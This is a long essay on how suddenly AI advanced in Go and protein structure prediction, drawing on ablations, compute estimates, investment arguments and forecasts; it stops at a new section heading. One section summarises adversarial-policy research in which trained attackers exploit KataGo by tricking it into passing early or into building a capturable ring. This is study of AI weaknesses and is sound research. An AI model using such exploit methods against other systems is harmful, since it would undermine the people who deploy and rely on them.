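| Technique removed | Specific to Go? | Elo points lost | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Varying the amount of search from move to move | No | 87 | 1.37× |
| Forcing exploration, then removing it from the training targets | No | 53 | 1.25× |
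| Layers that summarise the whole board | No | 176 | 1.60× |
| Predicting the opponent's reply | No | 74 | 1.30× |
| Predicting the final score and who owns each point | Yes | 190 | 1.65× |
| Go-specific inputs and minor optimisations | Yes | 161 | 1.55× |

Predicting who will own each point on the board helps because the network otherwise learns only who won the game. If a player lost by misjudging one corner, the network has to infer which part of the board was responsible. A network that also predicts ownership gets direct feedback on that corner.

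No single technique saved as much as half of the training time. The six factors multiply to about 9.1, with the general techniques contributing a factor of 3.6 and the Go-specific ones a factor of 2.6. That leaves a factor of five or six unexplained. Wu suspects that the short runs understated the benefit of the techniques, some of which became more useful as training went on, and that differences in implementation explain some of the rest.

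KataGo's history fits Hanson's view that most of an innovation's value comes from many small improvements. But KataGo's improvements all refined a training loop that DeepMind had already used to reach superhuman play, and they only made that level of play cheaper to reach. They also weaken the case that AlphaGo Zero's lead depended on Google's hardware, because someone who had known these techniques in 2017 could have matched AlphaGo Zero on a far smaller budget.

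### Superhuman programs with exploitable weaknesses

KataGo's code is public, so researchers could also look for opponents that could beat it. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained programs solely for this purpose. The training was much like AlphaGo Zero's, except that the attacking program played against a fixed copy of KataGo instead of itself. During its search, the attacking program could use KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies.

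The first attacker learned to trick KataGo into passing too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead under the scoring rules. It won 99.9 percent of games against KataGo playing without search, after training with 0.13 percent of the computing power used to train KataGo. The researchers then blocked the trick with a fixed rule about passing and trained a new attacker, which got KataGo to build a large ring of stones and then captured the whole group. Trained with less than 14 percent of KataGo's training computing power, it won more than 97 percent of games against a version that searched enough to be superhuman. It still won 72 percent when KataGo used ten million simulations per move.

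Neither attacker plays Go well, and human amateurs beat both. A single Elo scale can't account for this. The second attacker's 97 percent score against KataGo implies a lead of about 600 points, which would also put it far above every professional. KataGo's rating doesn't predict its results against such an opponent, because self-play had not prepared it for one.

DeepMind never released AlphaGo Zero, so outsiders have not been able to attack it directly. Other Go programs probably share KataGo's weakness. The same attacker beat other superhuman programs without further training, and human experts learned the method and won consistently with it. Wang and colleagues also describe another group's similar attack on a private replica of AlphaZero. That attack won 90 percent of games when the replica played without search and 65 percent when it used 800 simulations per move. KataGo's developers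 trained it on games against the attack, but the underlying weakness remained.

These attacks don't reduce AlphaGo Zero's lead in ordinary play, but they support Yudkowsky's guess, made after AlphaGo lost a game to Lee Sedol, that such programs could be superhuman and still have bugs. They are also a reason not to infer from a system's high average score that nobody could defeat it. This matters for scenarios in which an AI competes with people who are looking for its weaknesses.

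### How AlphaFold 2 works

The rules of Go determine who won, but no comparably simple rule identifies a protein's correct shape. AlphaFold 2 learns from known structures and the evolutionary record. In *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (Jumper, Evans and colleagues, 2021), it receives three inputs: the protein's amino acid sequence, a multiple sequence alignment of related proteins, and the structures of a few similar proteins if there are any.

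The network keeps two tables. For a protein of 300 amino acids with 500 related sequences, the first has 500 rows and 300 columns and holds information about the sequences. The second has 300 rows and 300 columns, and each entry holds information about how a pair of amino acids is related in space. The tables pass through 48 blocks of layers that DeepMind calls the Evoformer, and they update each other in every block. Correlated mutations in the sequence table change the estimates in the pair table, and the pair table affects which parts of the sequences the network compares next. Earlier methods had made this kind of transfer only once.

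The pair table also has to describe a shape that can exist in three dimensions. If one amino acid is 5 ångströms from a second, and the second is 5 ångströms from a third, the first and third can't be more than 10 ångströms apart. AlphaFold 2 has "triangle" updates, which let the entries for any three amino acids influence one another, so the network can learn such constraints without having them built in as fixed rules.

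Next, a structure module turns the tables into coordinates for every atom except hydrogen. It treats each amino acid as a separate rigid piece. All the pieces start at the same point, and the module repeatedly moves and rotates them into place. It can temporarily break the chain, which makes it easier to correct different parts at the same time. Because the system outputs a complete structure, training can adjust the whole network to reduce the difference between that structure and the experimental one. The original AlphaFold instead predicted distances, and a separate procedure then had to find a shape that fitted them.

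AlphaFold 2 feeds its result back in as an input and runs again up to three more times, which DeepMind calls recycling. To see how the predicted structure changes along the way, Jumper and colleagues trained extra structure modules to read out a structure after every block, which gave 192 intermediate structures per protein. For one bacterial protein, the right shape appeared within the first few blocks. For a difficult protein from the virus that causes COVID-19, the network kept rearranging parts of the structure through nearly all the blocks.

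### Where the parts came from

AlphaFold 2 had many precursors, including statistical methods that, from about 2010, inferred contacts from alignments. In 2016 Jinbo Xu's group predicted those contacts more accurately using deep residual networks, the same type of network as in AlphaGo Zero. In *AlphaFold2 @ CASP14*, AlQuraishi calls this the field's closest equivalent to the ImageNet result of 2012, when a deep neural network first clearly beat older methods of image recognition. Xu's work attracted far less attention than either version of AlphaFold.

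Xu's group and DeepMind then separately moved from predicting contacts to predicting distances. The original AlphaFold predicted a probability for each possible distance and combined these probabilities into a smooth energy function, whose lowest point gave the structure. DeepMind had first tried much more complicated ways of assembling a protein from fragments. According to *AlphaFold @ CASP13*, the team discovered halfway through the 2018 competition that a simple procedure for minimising the energy function worked well enough.

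Systems that output coordinates directly also existed by 2018. AlQuraishi had built one called RGN, and John Ingraham and colleagues had built another called NEMO. Both used much less evolutionary information than the leading methods and could not compete with them. The attention layers in AlphaFold 2, which determine what parts of its input the network combines, came from language processing. At about the same time, a team at Facebook developed a network that applied attention to alignments.

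Almost every part of AlphaFold 2 resembled existing work, but nobody else had put such parts together. In *The AlphaFold2 Method Paper* (2021), AlQuraishi, who reviewed DeepMind's paper before publication, estimated that the design contained the equivalent of six or seven solid machine-learning papers. He had expected DeepMind to have overcome some problems by brute force, but found that careful engineering, such as training on fragments of proteins instead of whole ones, had made this unnecessary.

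### Removing parts of AlphaFold 2

Jumper and colleagues conclude from DeepMind's ablations that a variety of mechanisms contribute to AlphaFold 2's accuracy, and that no single one accounts for it. The network still predicts structures very accurately with only one of its two kinds of triangle update, though it does better with both. The final step, which uses a physical model to remove impossible atomic positions, does not improve the accuracy score. At CASP14, DeepMind also ran the main part of the network several times per protein and combined the results. It later found that skipping this made the system eight times faster with almost no loss of accuracy.

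Removing the structure module's special attention mechanism, which operates on positions in three-dimensional space, made almost no difference as long as recycling remained. AlQuraishi found this the most surprising result, and many people had expected the mechanism to be the key to the system. Removing both the mechanism and recycling caused a large drop in accuracy, and AlQuraishi concluded that each could compensate for much of the loss of the other. They may not be full substitutes, since Jumper and colleagues write that recycling contributes markedly to accuracy.

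The same thing happened with the data. Many of AlphaFold 2's related sequences come from two large databases, BFD and MGnify, which include genetic material collected from soil, seawater and other environments. Jumper and colleagues ran the CASP14 proteins again without one or both of them:

| Databases removed | Change in mean GDT |
|---|---|
| BFD | −0.4 |
| MGnify | −0.7 |
| Both | −6.1 |

How much each database adds depends on whether the system already has the other. A system with neither would gain 5.4 points from adding BFD, and then 0.7 from adding MGnify. If MGnify came first, it would add 5.7 points and BFD only 0.4. The single removals therefore measure only the smaller gain for each database. These figures are also averages: most proteins hardly changed, while a few lost more than 20 points. Accuracy falls sharply when an alignment has fewer than about 30 sequences, and improves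 little beyond about 100.

Later systems have done without more of the original design. *Triangle Multiplication is All You Need for Biomolecular Structure Representations* (2026) removes the more computationally demanding kind of triangle update from models like AlphaFold 3 and makes them much more efficient. Apple's SimpleFold goes further and uses only standard attention layers of the kind found in language models. *Is attention all you need for protein folding?*, a post on the Oxford Protein Informatics Group's blog, describes SimpleFold as a little less accurate than AlphaFold 2 but much faster. These results suggest that some of AlphaFold 2's complexity helped DeepMind succeed first but was not permanently necessary. This weakens the support that AlphaFold 2 had seemed to give to Hanson's view that hard problems need complicated systems.

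### Retraining with less data

DeepMind released AlphaFold 2 without the code for training it, so outsiders couldn't at first test how much its success depended on the size of its training set. Ahdritz, Bouatta and colleagues (2024), in *OpenFold*, rebuilt the whole system, matched its accuracy, and then trained their version repeatedly on smaller sets of proteins. They scored the results with lDDT-Cα, which runs from 0 to 1 and measures how well the distances between nearby backbone atoms match those in the experimental structure.

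| Training set | lDDT-Cα |
|---|---|
| Full set, about 132,000 unique structures | 0.83 |
| 10,000 chains | 0.81 |
| 1,000 chains | 0.64 |
| Original AlphaFold at CASP13, over 100,000 chains | 0.62 |

AlphaFold 2's design slightly outscored the original AlphaFold even when it was trained on less than 1 percent of the structures. The comparison is loose because the test proteins were different, but the gap in training data is so large that better design, rather than more structures, must explain most of the improvement.

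OpenFold also worked when one kind of structure was scarce in its training data. Proteins are largely made of two patterns, spirals called alpha helices and flat arrangements called beta sheets. When the researchers trained the system almost entirely on proteins dominated by one pattern, it still scored above 0.7 on proteins containing both. The training sets did include small amounts of the other pattern, so the system had some examples of each to learn from.

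OpenFold reached about 90 percent of its final accuracy in the first 3 percent of its training time, and about 95 percent in the first 5 percent. In the later stages, it learned rarer structural patterns and produced fewer chemically impossible arrangements, and experimenters need that kind of detail.

These experiments have two important limits. The smaller training sets contained fewer structures, but each protein still came with its alignment, which the researchers had drawn from the full sequence databases. The experiments also started from a finished design, which DeepMind had developed with the whole public archive available for training and testing. Nobody knows whether DeepMind could have developed it with only 1,000 structures.

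### What each system needed from people

Silver and Hassabis (2017) presented AlphaGo Zero as a step towards methods that could work where human knowledge is too expensive, too unreliable or unavailable. AlphaFold 2, however, relied on human knowledge that took an enormous amount of labour to produce. Its training structures came from the Protein Data Bank, a public archive to which experimenters had contributed structures of around 100,000 different proteins. Even at three months of laboratory work each, these would represent 25,000 years of labour. AlphaFold 2 also used databases of protein sequences, one of which, BFD, drew on more than two billion sequences. Rothman (2023), in *Starting at Go*, credits decades of experimental work and the gradual development of statistical methods, alongside DeepMind's own innovations.

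Self-play worked for Go because the program could generate its own training data. It played 4.9 million games against itself in three days, and applying the rules to get the correct result of each game took almost no computation. AlphaFold 2 used a loosely similar method. DeepMind had a trained version predict structures for about 350,000 sequences, then trained a new version on a mixture of the most confident predictions and experimental structures. This improved accuracy considerably. But there was no rule to confirm that the predictions were right, and the first version had to learn from experimental structures before it could make any.

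Yudkowsky's claim that AI can do without accumulated human knowledge therefore holds only partly for AlphaGo Zero. The system needed no human knowledge of how to play well, in a game where a computer can check any line of play for itself. But it did need the exact rules, and DeepMind also matched the network to the board's grid and used the fact that Go positions can be rotated and reflected. The learning method was based on decades of published research.

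AlphaFold 2 is a counterexample to any broader version of the claim, though it only partly supports Hanson's view. It needed the facts that biologists had collected, but much less of their theory. For example, the network learned to build hydrogen bonds, which help hold proteins together, without DeepMind programming in a formula for them. Its dependence on those facts also didn't slow DeepMind down much. The structures were free to download, and the main training run took about a week, plus four days of fine-tuning. A newcomer could use the results of half a century of experiments almost at once. If accumulated knowledge is public and machine-readable, an AI's need for it does little to prevent a sudden lead.

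When too few experiments have been done, progress may have to wait for laboratory work, however good the learning method is. Tunyasuvunakool, Adler and colleagues (2021) point out in *Highly accurate protein structure prediction for the human proteome* that, after decades of work, experimental structures covered only 17 percent of the amino acids in human proteins. AlphaFold 2 could still fill many of the gaps because it had been trained on enough other proteins. For RNA, Ahdritz and colleagues counted only 1,664 structures in the archive. Their results with small protein training sets made them hope that similar systems could succeed with RNA too. CASP's poor results for RNA since then suggest that this isn't so easy, perhaps because RNA has less informative alignments than proteins as well as fewer structures.

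### Ablations and the pace of progress

Because an ablation starts from a system that already works, it can measure how much worse the system becomes without a component, but not how long people needed to find that component or how many alternatives they tried first. AlphaGo Zero's merged network is easy to describe and added about 600 Elo points, but neither fact shows how long DeepMind took to think of it, or how likely another laboratory would have been to do so in the same year.

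How large an advance looks also depends on the order in which researchers add components. Whichever of BFD and MGnify they had added first would have looked like a breakthrough, and the other like a minor refinement. A field could therefore make one jump and then a series of small steps, or the reverse, and end up with the same system and the same ablation results. Ablations also cannot show which missing component would produce the next large gain, because they can only test components that already exist.

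Expert estimates of the pace are not much more certain. Soon after CASP14, AlQuraishi told a friend that academic researchers would have needed about ten years to match AlphaFold 2, while the friend thought two. After reading the full method, AlQuraishi settled on at least five or six years, but he still had to guess how quickly other people would have had the same ideas.

In *Coevolution took us here, but it's not enough*, Outeiral (2026) argues that AlphaFold 2 has not led to improvements that far surpass it in the five years since DeepMind published the method. He writes that one would expect an advance like AlphaFold 2 to start a series of such improvements, as the transistor did.

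## Investment and computing power

AlQuraishi and his friend disagreed about how long academic researchers would have needed to match AlphaFold 2. The question is hard partly because the answer depends on how much effort those researchers would have made. Trends in Go ratings and CASP scores likewise reflect the people and machines each field had at the time. A newcomer with far more of both may perform well above the trend even if progress has become no easier. If greater resources explain the two jumps, they are weak evidence about fields that already attract heavy investment.

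### Adjusting a trend for effort

Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher, made this argument in 2016, soon after AlphaGo's win over Fan Hui. He accepted that AlphaGo might be a few years ahead of schedule, judged only by reported performance. But that schedule was based on the results of small teams with little data and modest hardware. People should have expected a result above the trend once someone put much more effort, data and hardware into Go. Brundage thought it was unclear whether AlphaGo exactly matched a trend adjusted for these inputs, because hardly anyone was modelling such trends rigorously.

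Christiano mainly emphasizes the number of people working on a problem. In his 2021 discussion with Cotra and Yudkowsky, he explained the fast progress in Go by saying that "there was extremely little investment in playing better go". When few people work on a problem, many fairly easy improvements remain undiscovered, and a large team can find several years' worth at once. This is less likely in a crowded field, where someone has usually found them already. Christiano added that even the first AlphaGo had taken much more engineering than any previous Go program. AlphaZero's much smaller lead in the more crowded field of chess fits this explanation.

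As a hypothetical example, suppose Go programmers together put in five person-years of work a year and gained 200 Elo points from it. A laboratory of 15 equally productive people would put in 30 person-years over two years and gain 1,200 points, which would have taken the earlier programmers six years. The laboratory would therefore end up four years ahead. If the earlier programmers had put in ten person-years a year for the same 200 points, the laboratory would end up only one year ahead. The explanation therefore depends heavily on how much work went into Go before DeepMind arrived, and neither Brundage nor Christiano gave a figure for that.

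### Computing power in play and in training

AlphaGo Zero used four TPUs to play a game, a twelfth as many as the 48 used by AlphaGo Lee, but this ratio does not hold for training. One popular summary of the paper by Silver and colleagues overlooked this difference and concluded that AlphaGo Zero had needed a twelfth of the computing power.

According to NVIDIA's slide presentation *Doing More with More*, DeepMind used 64 GPUs and 19 CPU servers to adjust the network's weights during the 40-day run. Most of the computation went into generating 29 million games of self-play. At 1,600 simulations a move and around 200 moves a game, the network had to evaluate about 9 trillion positions. By one estimate, a single GPU would have taken 15.5 years to generate just the 4.9 million games of the shorter, three-day run, so finishing them in three days would have taken about 1,900 such GPUs.

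Researchers compare training runs by the total number of arithmetic operations, usually called training compute. OpenAI's *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero*, published in 2018, put AlphaGo Zero at 300,000 times the training compute of AlexNet, the network behind the ImageNet result of 2012. AlexNet took about 4.7 × 10¹⁷ operations, so AlphaGo Zero took about 1.4 × 10²³. Multiplying 9 trillion position evaluations by the roughly 30 billion operations that a network of AlphaGo Zero's size needs for each one gives a higher figure, about 3 × 10²³. The two figures are compatible, since OpenAI aimed only to be correct within a factor of two or three.

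*The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* (Thompson, Ge and Manso, 2022) estimates that training AlphaFold 2 took about 1.2 × 10²² operations. It multiplies the number of chips by their maximum speed and the training time, but chips seldom run at full speed. At a third of full speed, a common assumption, the total is about 4 × 10²¹. *“AI and Compute” trend isn't predictive of what is happening* (Lyzhov, 2021) also assumes a third of full speed for the original AlphaFold, which trained on eight GPUs for five days.

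| System | Operations in training |
|---|---|
| AlphaFold (2018) | 1 × 10²⁰ |
| AlphaFold 2 (2020) | 4 × 10²¹ |
| AlphaGo Zero, three-day run | 2.5 × 10²² |
| AlphaGo Zero, 40-day run | 1.4 to 3 × 10²³ |
| GPT-3 (2020) | 3 × 10²³ |

The compute estimate for the three-day run assumes a network half as deep as the 40-day run's and about a sixth as many games. The three-day run already beat AlphaGo Lee, so DeepMind used most of AlphaGo Zero's training compute to widen its lead over AlphaGo Lee. AlphaFold 2 used between 1/75 and 1/35 as much compute as the 40-day run.

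Estimates in dollars are much less reliable. In *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning*, Sevilla, Heim and colleagues (2022) cite figures of $35 million for AlphaGo Zero and $4.6 million for GPT-3, and call both rough. By most estimates, GPT-3 used at least as much computing power as AlphaGo Zero. Chips became cheaper between 2017 and 2020, but probably not by enough to explain a nearly eightfold difference. OpenAI believed in 2018 that the hardware for the largest training runs cost less than $10 million to buy, and a company can reuse those chips. DeepMind's real cost was probably well below $35 million.

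### An outlier in spending

AlphaGo Zero's training compute was also a jump. *Tracking large-scale AI models* (Rahman, Owen and You, 2024) lists AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero as the first two systems trained with more than 10²³ operations, over ten times as many as any system before them. No other system came close until Google's chatbot Meena in 2020, and the 2024 list contains no later game-playing program at that scale.

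Sevilla and colleagues tested how much these two systems affect the overall trend. They fitted a line to the systems that set records for training compute between 2016 and 2022, using a logarithmic scale, where steady exponential growth appears as a straight line. R² is the share of the variation that the line accounts for, and an R² of 1 is a perfect fit.

| Record-setting systems, 2016–2022 | Number | Doubling time | R² | Plausible growth per year |
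|---|---|---|---|---|
| With AlphaGo Master and Zero | 7 | 8.5 months | 0.66 | 2× to 40× |
| Without them | 9 | 7.5 months | 0.93 | 2× to 4× |

Leaving the two systems out makes the trend only slightly steeper. Over six years, the difference in doubling time adds up to a factor of about two. (The paper's text gives a doubling time of one year with both systems included, but its results table gives 8.5 months.) The fit changes far more, since with both systems in the data the slope is so uncertain that yearly growth could be anything from twofold to fortyfold.

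Removing the two systems leaves more records than before, because AlphaGo Zero set the record so high in 2017 that several later systems failed to break it. Without it, those systems count as record-setters, and some of the improvement in fit comes from these added points. Both fits also rest on fewer than ten systems, and Sevilla and colleagues warn against relying on trends in records because outliers tend to dominate them. They think the most likely explanation for the largest systems of this period is a "drastic departure in funding".

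AlphaGo Zero's position near the end of OpenAI's 2018 graph also made growth in computing power look very fast, with a doubling every 3.4 months. Lyzhov found less than one further doubling in the next three years. If the OpenAI trend had continued, the largest training run by 2021 would have been about 100 times as large as GPT-3's. Someone who treated DeepMind's spending on Go as part of a regular trend would have badly overestimated how much laboratories would soon spend on language models.

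Extra computing power may explain part of AlphaGo Zero's strength, but to predict that strength from an adjusted trend, a forecaster in 2015 would have had to foresee that a company would use more than ten times as much computing power on a board game as anyone had before. The surprise would then be DeepMind's spending rather than the program's rating.

### Trends against computing power

Thompson and colleagues provide the most direct test of how much knowing the budget would have helped a forecaster, because they compared performance with computing power in several fields. Across 104 Go programs, ten times as much computing power was associated with 246 more Elo points on average. *Performance Trends in AI* (2017) describes a similar relationship in Brundage's graph of AlphaGo's rating on different amounts of hardware, where exponential growth in hardware brought roughly linear gains or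 less.

Computing power accounts for only 49 percent of the variation in the ratings of those Go programs. Their ratings typically differ from the fitted line by about 400 points, so a forecast from the line could easily be off by 800 points in either direction. Thompson and colleagues found that Go programs gained an average of 84 points a year, which makes 800 points more than nine years of progress. A program could be that far ahead of the adjusted trend and still fall within its normal scatter.

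AlphaGo Zero was further from the fitted line than that. Four TPUs can perform a few hundred trillion operations a second, and the line gives a rating a little under 3,000 for a program running on such hardware. Thompson and colleagues list AlphaGo Zero at 5,135. Some of the gap may be an artefact, because they converted the ranks of earlier programs using the European Go Federation's scale, which counts an amateur grade as 100 points, while DeepMind's scale counts it as 230. Even so, the hardware AlphaGo Zero played on does not come close to explaining its rating.

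Training compute might explain more, but no one could have fitted a trend to it in advance, because earlier Go programs relied on search and hand-written rules, with little or no training. The amount of training compute needed to reach a given playing strength also changes quickly. In 2019, KataGo cut it roughly fiftyfold.

Before AlphaGo, the developers of MoGo had run it on supercomputers in 2008, but this did not bring it close to professional strength. Thompson and colleagues find a peak in the cost of Go hardware that year and another with AlphaGo. DeepMind added a method that could make use of the hardware. Thompson and colleagues acknowledge that the share they attribute to computing power implicitly includes the new algorithms needed to exploit it.

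The data for proteins are much thinner. Thompson and colleagues reviewed around 200 papers from CASP and found usable figures on computing power for five systems, including both versions of AlphaFold. Among these, a tenfold increase in computing power was associated with a gain of 6.7 points in GDT_TS (R² = 0.87). AlphaFold 2 used about 35 times as much training compute as its predecessor, which on this estimate corresponds to a gain of about 10 points. Its actual gain on the hardest targets was about 25. With so few systems, however, the true slope could plausibly be anywhere between 2 and 11 points per tenfold increase, and the estimate itself depends partly on AlphaFold 2's score. The five systems also show no reliable rise in computing power over time. A forecaster in 2019 would have had almost no data for adjusting the CASP trend to account for computing power.

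### Hundreds of researchers

The small-field explanation fits protein structure prediction less well than Go. AlQuraishi estimated in *AlphaFold @ CASP13* that dozens of academic groups worked on structure prediction, with a total number of researchers probably in the low hundreds. CASP let all these groups see which methods worked and copy them, so they should have found any easy improvements quickly.

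The first AlphaFold, in 2018, drew mostly on ideas from outside DeepMind. *AlphaFold at CASP13*, the journal version of AlQuraishi's post, traces it to two ideas that academic groups had developed in the preceding years. Jinbo Xu told Scientific American that DeepMind's approach had been broadly similar to those of other teams (*DeepMind's AI Makes Gigantic Leap in Solving Protein Structures*). A lead of a little under two years is about what Christiano's account would predict when a well-funded laboratory enters a moderately crowded field.

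The jump in 2020 is harder to explain this way. By then the best other groups had overtaken DeepMind's first method, yet DeepMind's lead grew. More work on the 2018 system wasn't enough. DeepMind's team first tried to extend it but eventually "hit the wall", according to Scientific American, and then designed a different kind of network.

A defender of the small-field explanation can answer that protein prediction had many researchers but very little investment for a problem of its importance. The 200 researchers were split among 50 groups, an average of four per group, and each group had to publish its own results instead of combining its work with the others'. The companies with the most to gain had also stayed away. Macdrifter's *AlphaFold CASP13 “What just happened?”* (2018) quotes AlQuraishi, who found it embarrassing that drug companies with hundreds of thousands of employees had let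 a complete outsider win. He blamed their research departments for concentrating on particular drug targets and neglecting basic science.

The academics probably did not lack computing power. Rahman and colleagues put the cost of a training run of 10²³ operations at hundreds of thousands of dollars or more, at 2023 prices. AlphaFold 2's final run used about a twenty-fifth as many operations, which suggests a cost in the tens of thousands of dollars, an amount a university group could have afforded. But this estimate excludes earlier experiments and the salaries of a large team of engineers. Heavier spending on computing came after AlphaFold 2's success. Epoch AI's *Biological Sequence Models in the Context of the AI Directives* reports that training compute for models of proteins and DNA grew eight to ten times a year over six years, and that by early 2024 both academic and industrial laboratories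 had trained such models with 10²² operations or more.

The sizes of the jumps partly support Christiano. AlphaFold 2 was about two and a half years ahead of the recent trend, while AlphaGo Zero was roughly ten years ahead, and he would expect a smaller jump in a more crowded field. But the ceiling on GDT_TS ruled out a ten-year jump, and in its details AlphaFold 2 arrived seven to nine years earlier than AlQuraishi expected. The small-field explanation fits Go well, the first AlphaFold fairly well, and AlphaFold 2 only if investment matters more than the number of people.

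### Where a field ends

In a later online exchange with Christiano, a critic argued that the explanation depends too much on how one defines a field. Many people worked on flight before the Wright brothers if balloons and airships count, but far fewer worked on heavier-than-air machines. When a start-up beats a large company, someone can always say afterwards that few others were working on the start-up's exact problem. The critic imagined a gradualist explaining a sudden takeoff the same way, by saying that AI had been a crowded field but few people had worked on the particular technology behind the takeoff.

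The size of the field behind AlphaFold 2 also depends on how the field is defined. Hundreds of people worked on structure prediction, but only a few had built networks that output coordinates directly. Someone who wants to call the field small can use the narrower definition, but only after learning which approach won.

One reply is that the theory should make different predictions for narrow and broad areas, because progress in any narrow area is uneven and the unevenness averages out over a broad one. This reply works if people choose the boundary of the area before they check the prediction. The critic also doubted that averaging removes as much unevenness as gradualists think, because a few areas have far more impact than the rest.

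Christiano himself replied that a new approach usually starts out worse than the old one and needs a lot of work to catch up. In a small field, nobody may notice it until it takes the lead. In a large one, people see its promise and start investing well before then, so an observer can track the fairly smooth progress of both approaches and estimate when the new one will overtake the old. The early coordinate-predicting networks of 2018 fit the first part of this account, since they were public and performed worse than the leading methods. But outsiders never saw the new approach catch up, because that happened inside DeepMind between one CASP and the next. Christiano accepted that a private project might put in perhaps 20 person-years before announcing anything, but he thought such cases were becoming rarer. Gradual progress that only the developers can see does little to help others prepare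 for a sudden advance.

The critic also objects that Christiano may have cause and effect reversed. Christiano assumes that crowding makes progress smooth, but fields may instead attract crowds because they offer many small, achievable improvements, while fields that depend on a few large insights stay small because few people can contribute. Crowding would then be a sign that progress is smooth at present, but it wouldn't prevent a sudden jump if someone later found a large insight. Go and protein prediction can't settle which explanation is right, since nobody can rerun either field with ten times as many people.

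### Adjusting in advance

An adjusted forecast for Go in 2014 would have required estimates of how much work was going into existing programs, how many Elo points extra work and hardware would add, and how likely a large company was to enter. Only the relationship between hardware and playing strength had been studied much. A forecaster could have avoided estimating the chance of a large company entering by making a conditional prediction, such as how strong a program would become within two years if a company assigned 15 people to it. Brundage wanted forecasts of this kind, with ranges for different levels of effort, data and hardware. They would also have answered the objection about boundaries, because the forecaster would have had to name the field before anyone knew the winner.

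Protein prediction came closer to a fair test because, after December 2018, everyone in the field knew that DeepMind had entered, that it was well funded and roughly how its system worked. AlQuraishi took DeepMind's entry into account and still expected far less than AlphaFold 2 achieved. To predict the result, he would also have needed to know that the team would change its approach and that the new approach would work.

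## Forecasts before the events, and a wager after them

Few forecasts other than AlQuraishi's survive from before the two results. Most are offhand remarks by specialists, and the rest come mainly from Metaculus, a website that combines its users' probabilities for future events. Because this record was thin, Christiano and Yudkowsky eventually agreed on a test involving a future event.

### How long people gave Go

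Google Research's *AlphaGo*, which announced DeepMind's win over Fan Hui, said experts had predicted it would take at least another ten years for a computer to beat an elite professional. One of those experts was probably Rémi Coulom, who wrote the program Crazy Stone. When Wired asked him in 2014 when a program would win without a handicap, his answer was much more tentative than Google's statement. He said "maybe ten years" and added that he did not like to make predictions, according to the blog post *The Mystery of Go* (2014), which reproduces his answer.

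Taken at face value, Coulom's guess was eight years too pessimistic. Feng-Hsiung Hsu, the chief engineer of Deep Blue, had made much the same guess in 2007, and it turned out to be about right. But Hsu expected chess-style search to succeed and doubted that Monte Carlo methods would play a significant part, whereas AlphaGo relied on Monte Carlo tree search. One reader of the blog post asked whether anyone had tried deep neural networks with reinforcement learning (training by trial and error), but assumed that this would not match the best existing programs. Another guessed ten years but thought the date was hard to predict because so little money went into computer Go.

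Other specialists were more optimistic. In *AIs Have Mastered Chess. Will Go Be Next?*, a 2014 IEEE Spectrum article by three Go programmers, Jonathan Schaeffer found it plausible that a computer would soon beat the best players, although ten years earlier he had not expected to live to see it. In early 2015 Michael Bowling, whose group had essentially solved a two-player form of poker, told Miles Brundage that superhuman Go would take five years at most. Around the same time, a gathering of game-AI experts generally agreed that a concerted effort by a company like Google could speed up progress. Brundage knew of no rigorous survey of expert opinion, so it is unclear whether Coulom's or Bowling's view was more typical.

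In 2011 the programmer Hiroshi Yamashita extrapolated the trend in Go programs' strength and predicted that they would overtake the best humans in four years. He was off by about one year, but his date was nearly right only because two errors cancelled out. Programs barely improved between 2012 and early 2015, and then AlphaGo more than made up the shortfall. Repeating the extrapolation in early 2015 would probably have given a later date. A year after that, it would have given an earlier date again, because programmers outside DeepMind had started using neural networks. Facebook's program gained two or three dan within a few months, and an experimental version of Zen briefly reached 7 dan on the KGS server in January 2016.

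Metaculus users put the chance that a program would beat a top player during 2016 at about 30 percent before the Fan Hui result and 90 percent after it. They gave AlphaGo a 64 percent chance of winning its match against Lee Sedol. If the 90 and 64 percent figures reflect the same beliefs, users thought that even if AlphaGo lost to Lee in March, a program would probably beat him or another top player by December.

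Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, had already hinted at a breakthrough when the question opened. The users' 30 percent forecast may have been a response to that hint rather than to any trend in Go programs, so it can't show what a well-informed outsider would have expected without a hint from DeepMind.

Forecasters had less evidence for predicting AlphaGo Zero. According to the IEEE Spectrum article, programs that had to learn unfamiliar games from the rules alone, including by playing against themselves, had not yet managed it effectively. Three years later self-play produced the strongest Go program in the world. Here too DeepMind had mentioned the idea in advance. Hassabis said in early 2016 that the company might try training AlphaGo entirely by self-play, though outsiders did not know whether this would work.

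### Protein forecasts

From early 2019, Metaculus users put the probability of a breakthrough in protein structure prediction by 2031 above 80 percent. They had already seen the first version of AlphaFold win at CASP13. *Are We Surprised by AI Milestones?*, a Metaculus essay by one of the site's users, therefore answers "No" for protein folding, arguing that a breakthrough was hardly in doubt by the time anyone asked the question.

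That answer covers whether a breakthrough would happen, but not when. Suppose users thought it equally likely at each of the six CASP rounds from 2020 to 2030. If p is the chance per round, an 80 percent chance overall means that (1 − p)⁶ = 0.2, so p is about 0.24. On that assumption, success at the next round had about a one-in-four chance, so it was early but not very surprising. AlphaFold 2 also didn't strictly meet the question's conditions, which required a score of 90. The essay credits it with 87, its median for the hardest class of targets.

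The essay's list also includes StarCraft and programming, where progress did surprise Metaculus users. Before DeepMind's AlphaStar beat a professional StarCraft player in January 2019, they had expected such a win to come 18 months later than it did. The essay's author admits to not having decided in advance what would count as a surprise, and points out that good forecasters should overestimate progress about as often as they underestimate it. Metaculus users did overestimate it for Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game they had expected AI to master sooner.

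### Surprise and trend

Expert surprise and a break in a trend can each occur without the other. The version of AlphaGo that beat Fan Hui was between one and six years ahead of the trend in Go ratings, and it surprised Coulom much more than Bowling. An event that is exactly on trend can still shock an expert who has never plotted the record, while the people building a system may expect a large break from the trend months before anyone else hears about it.

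Experts' surprise is therefore weak evidence of a discontinuity in AI Impacts' sense. Their surprise still matters to anyone who hopes to get a warning from gradual progress, because a smooth curve is little use if nobody knows what will happen at each point along it.

Readers of Yudkowsky and Christiano argued over this in late 2021, using GPT-3 as the example. One commenter plotted perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, and estimated that GPT-3 was only a year or two ahead of the trend. The writer Gwern Branwen replied that perplexity couldn't be used to predict which abilities would appear when, and asked who had predicted GPT-3's ability to learn a task from a few examples. Yudkowsky agreed, and said that people want to know when humans will land on the Moon, not whether brain size has followed a smooth trend. Christiano answered that he was happy to forecast money,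 jobs or any benchmark in use, and that Yudkowsky should propose something else if he thought these were the wrong things to measure.

### Looking for something to bet on

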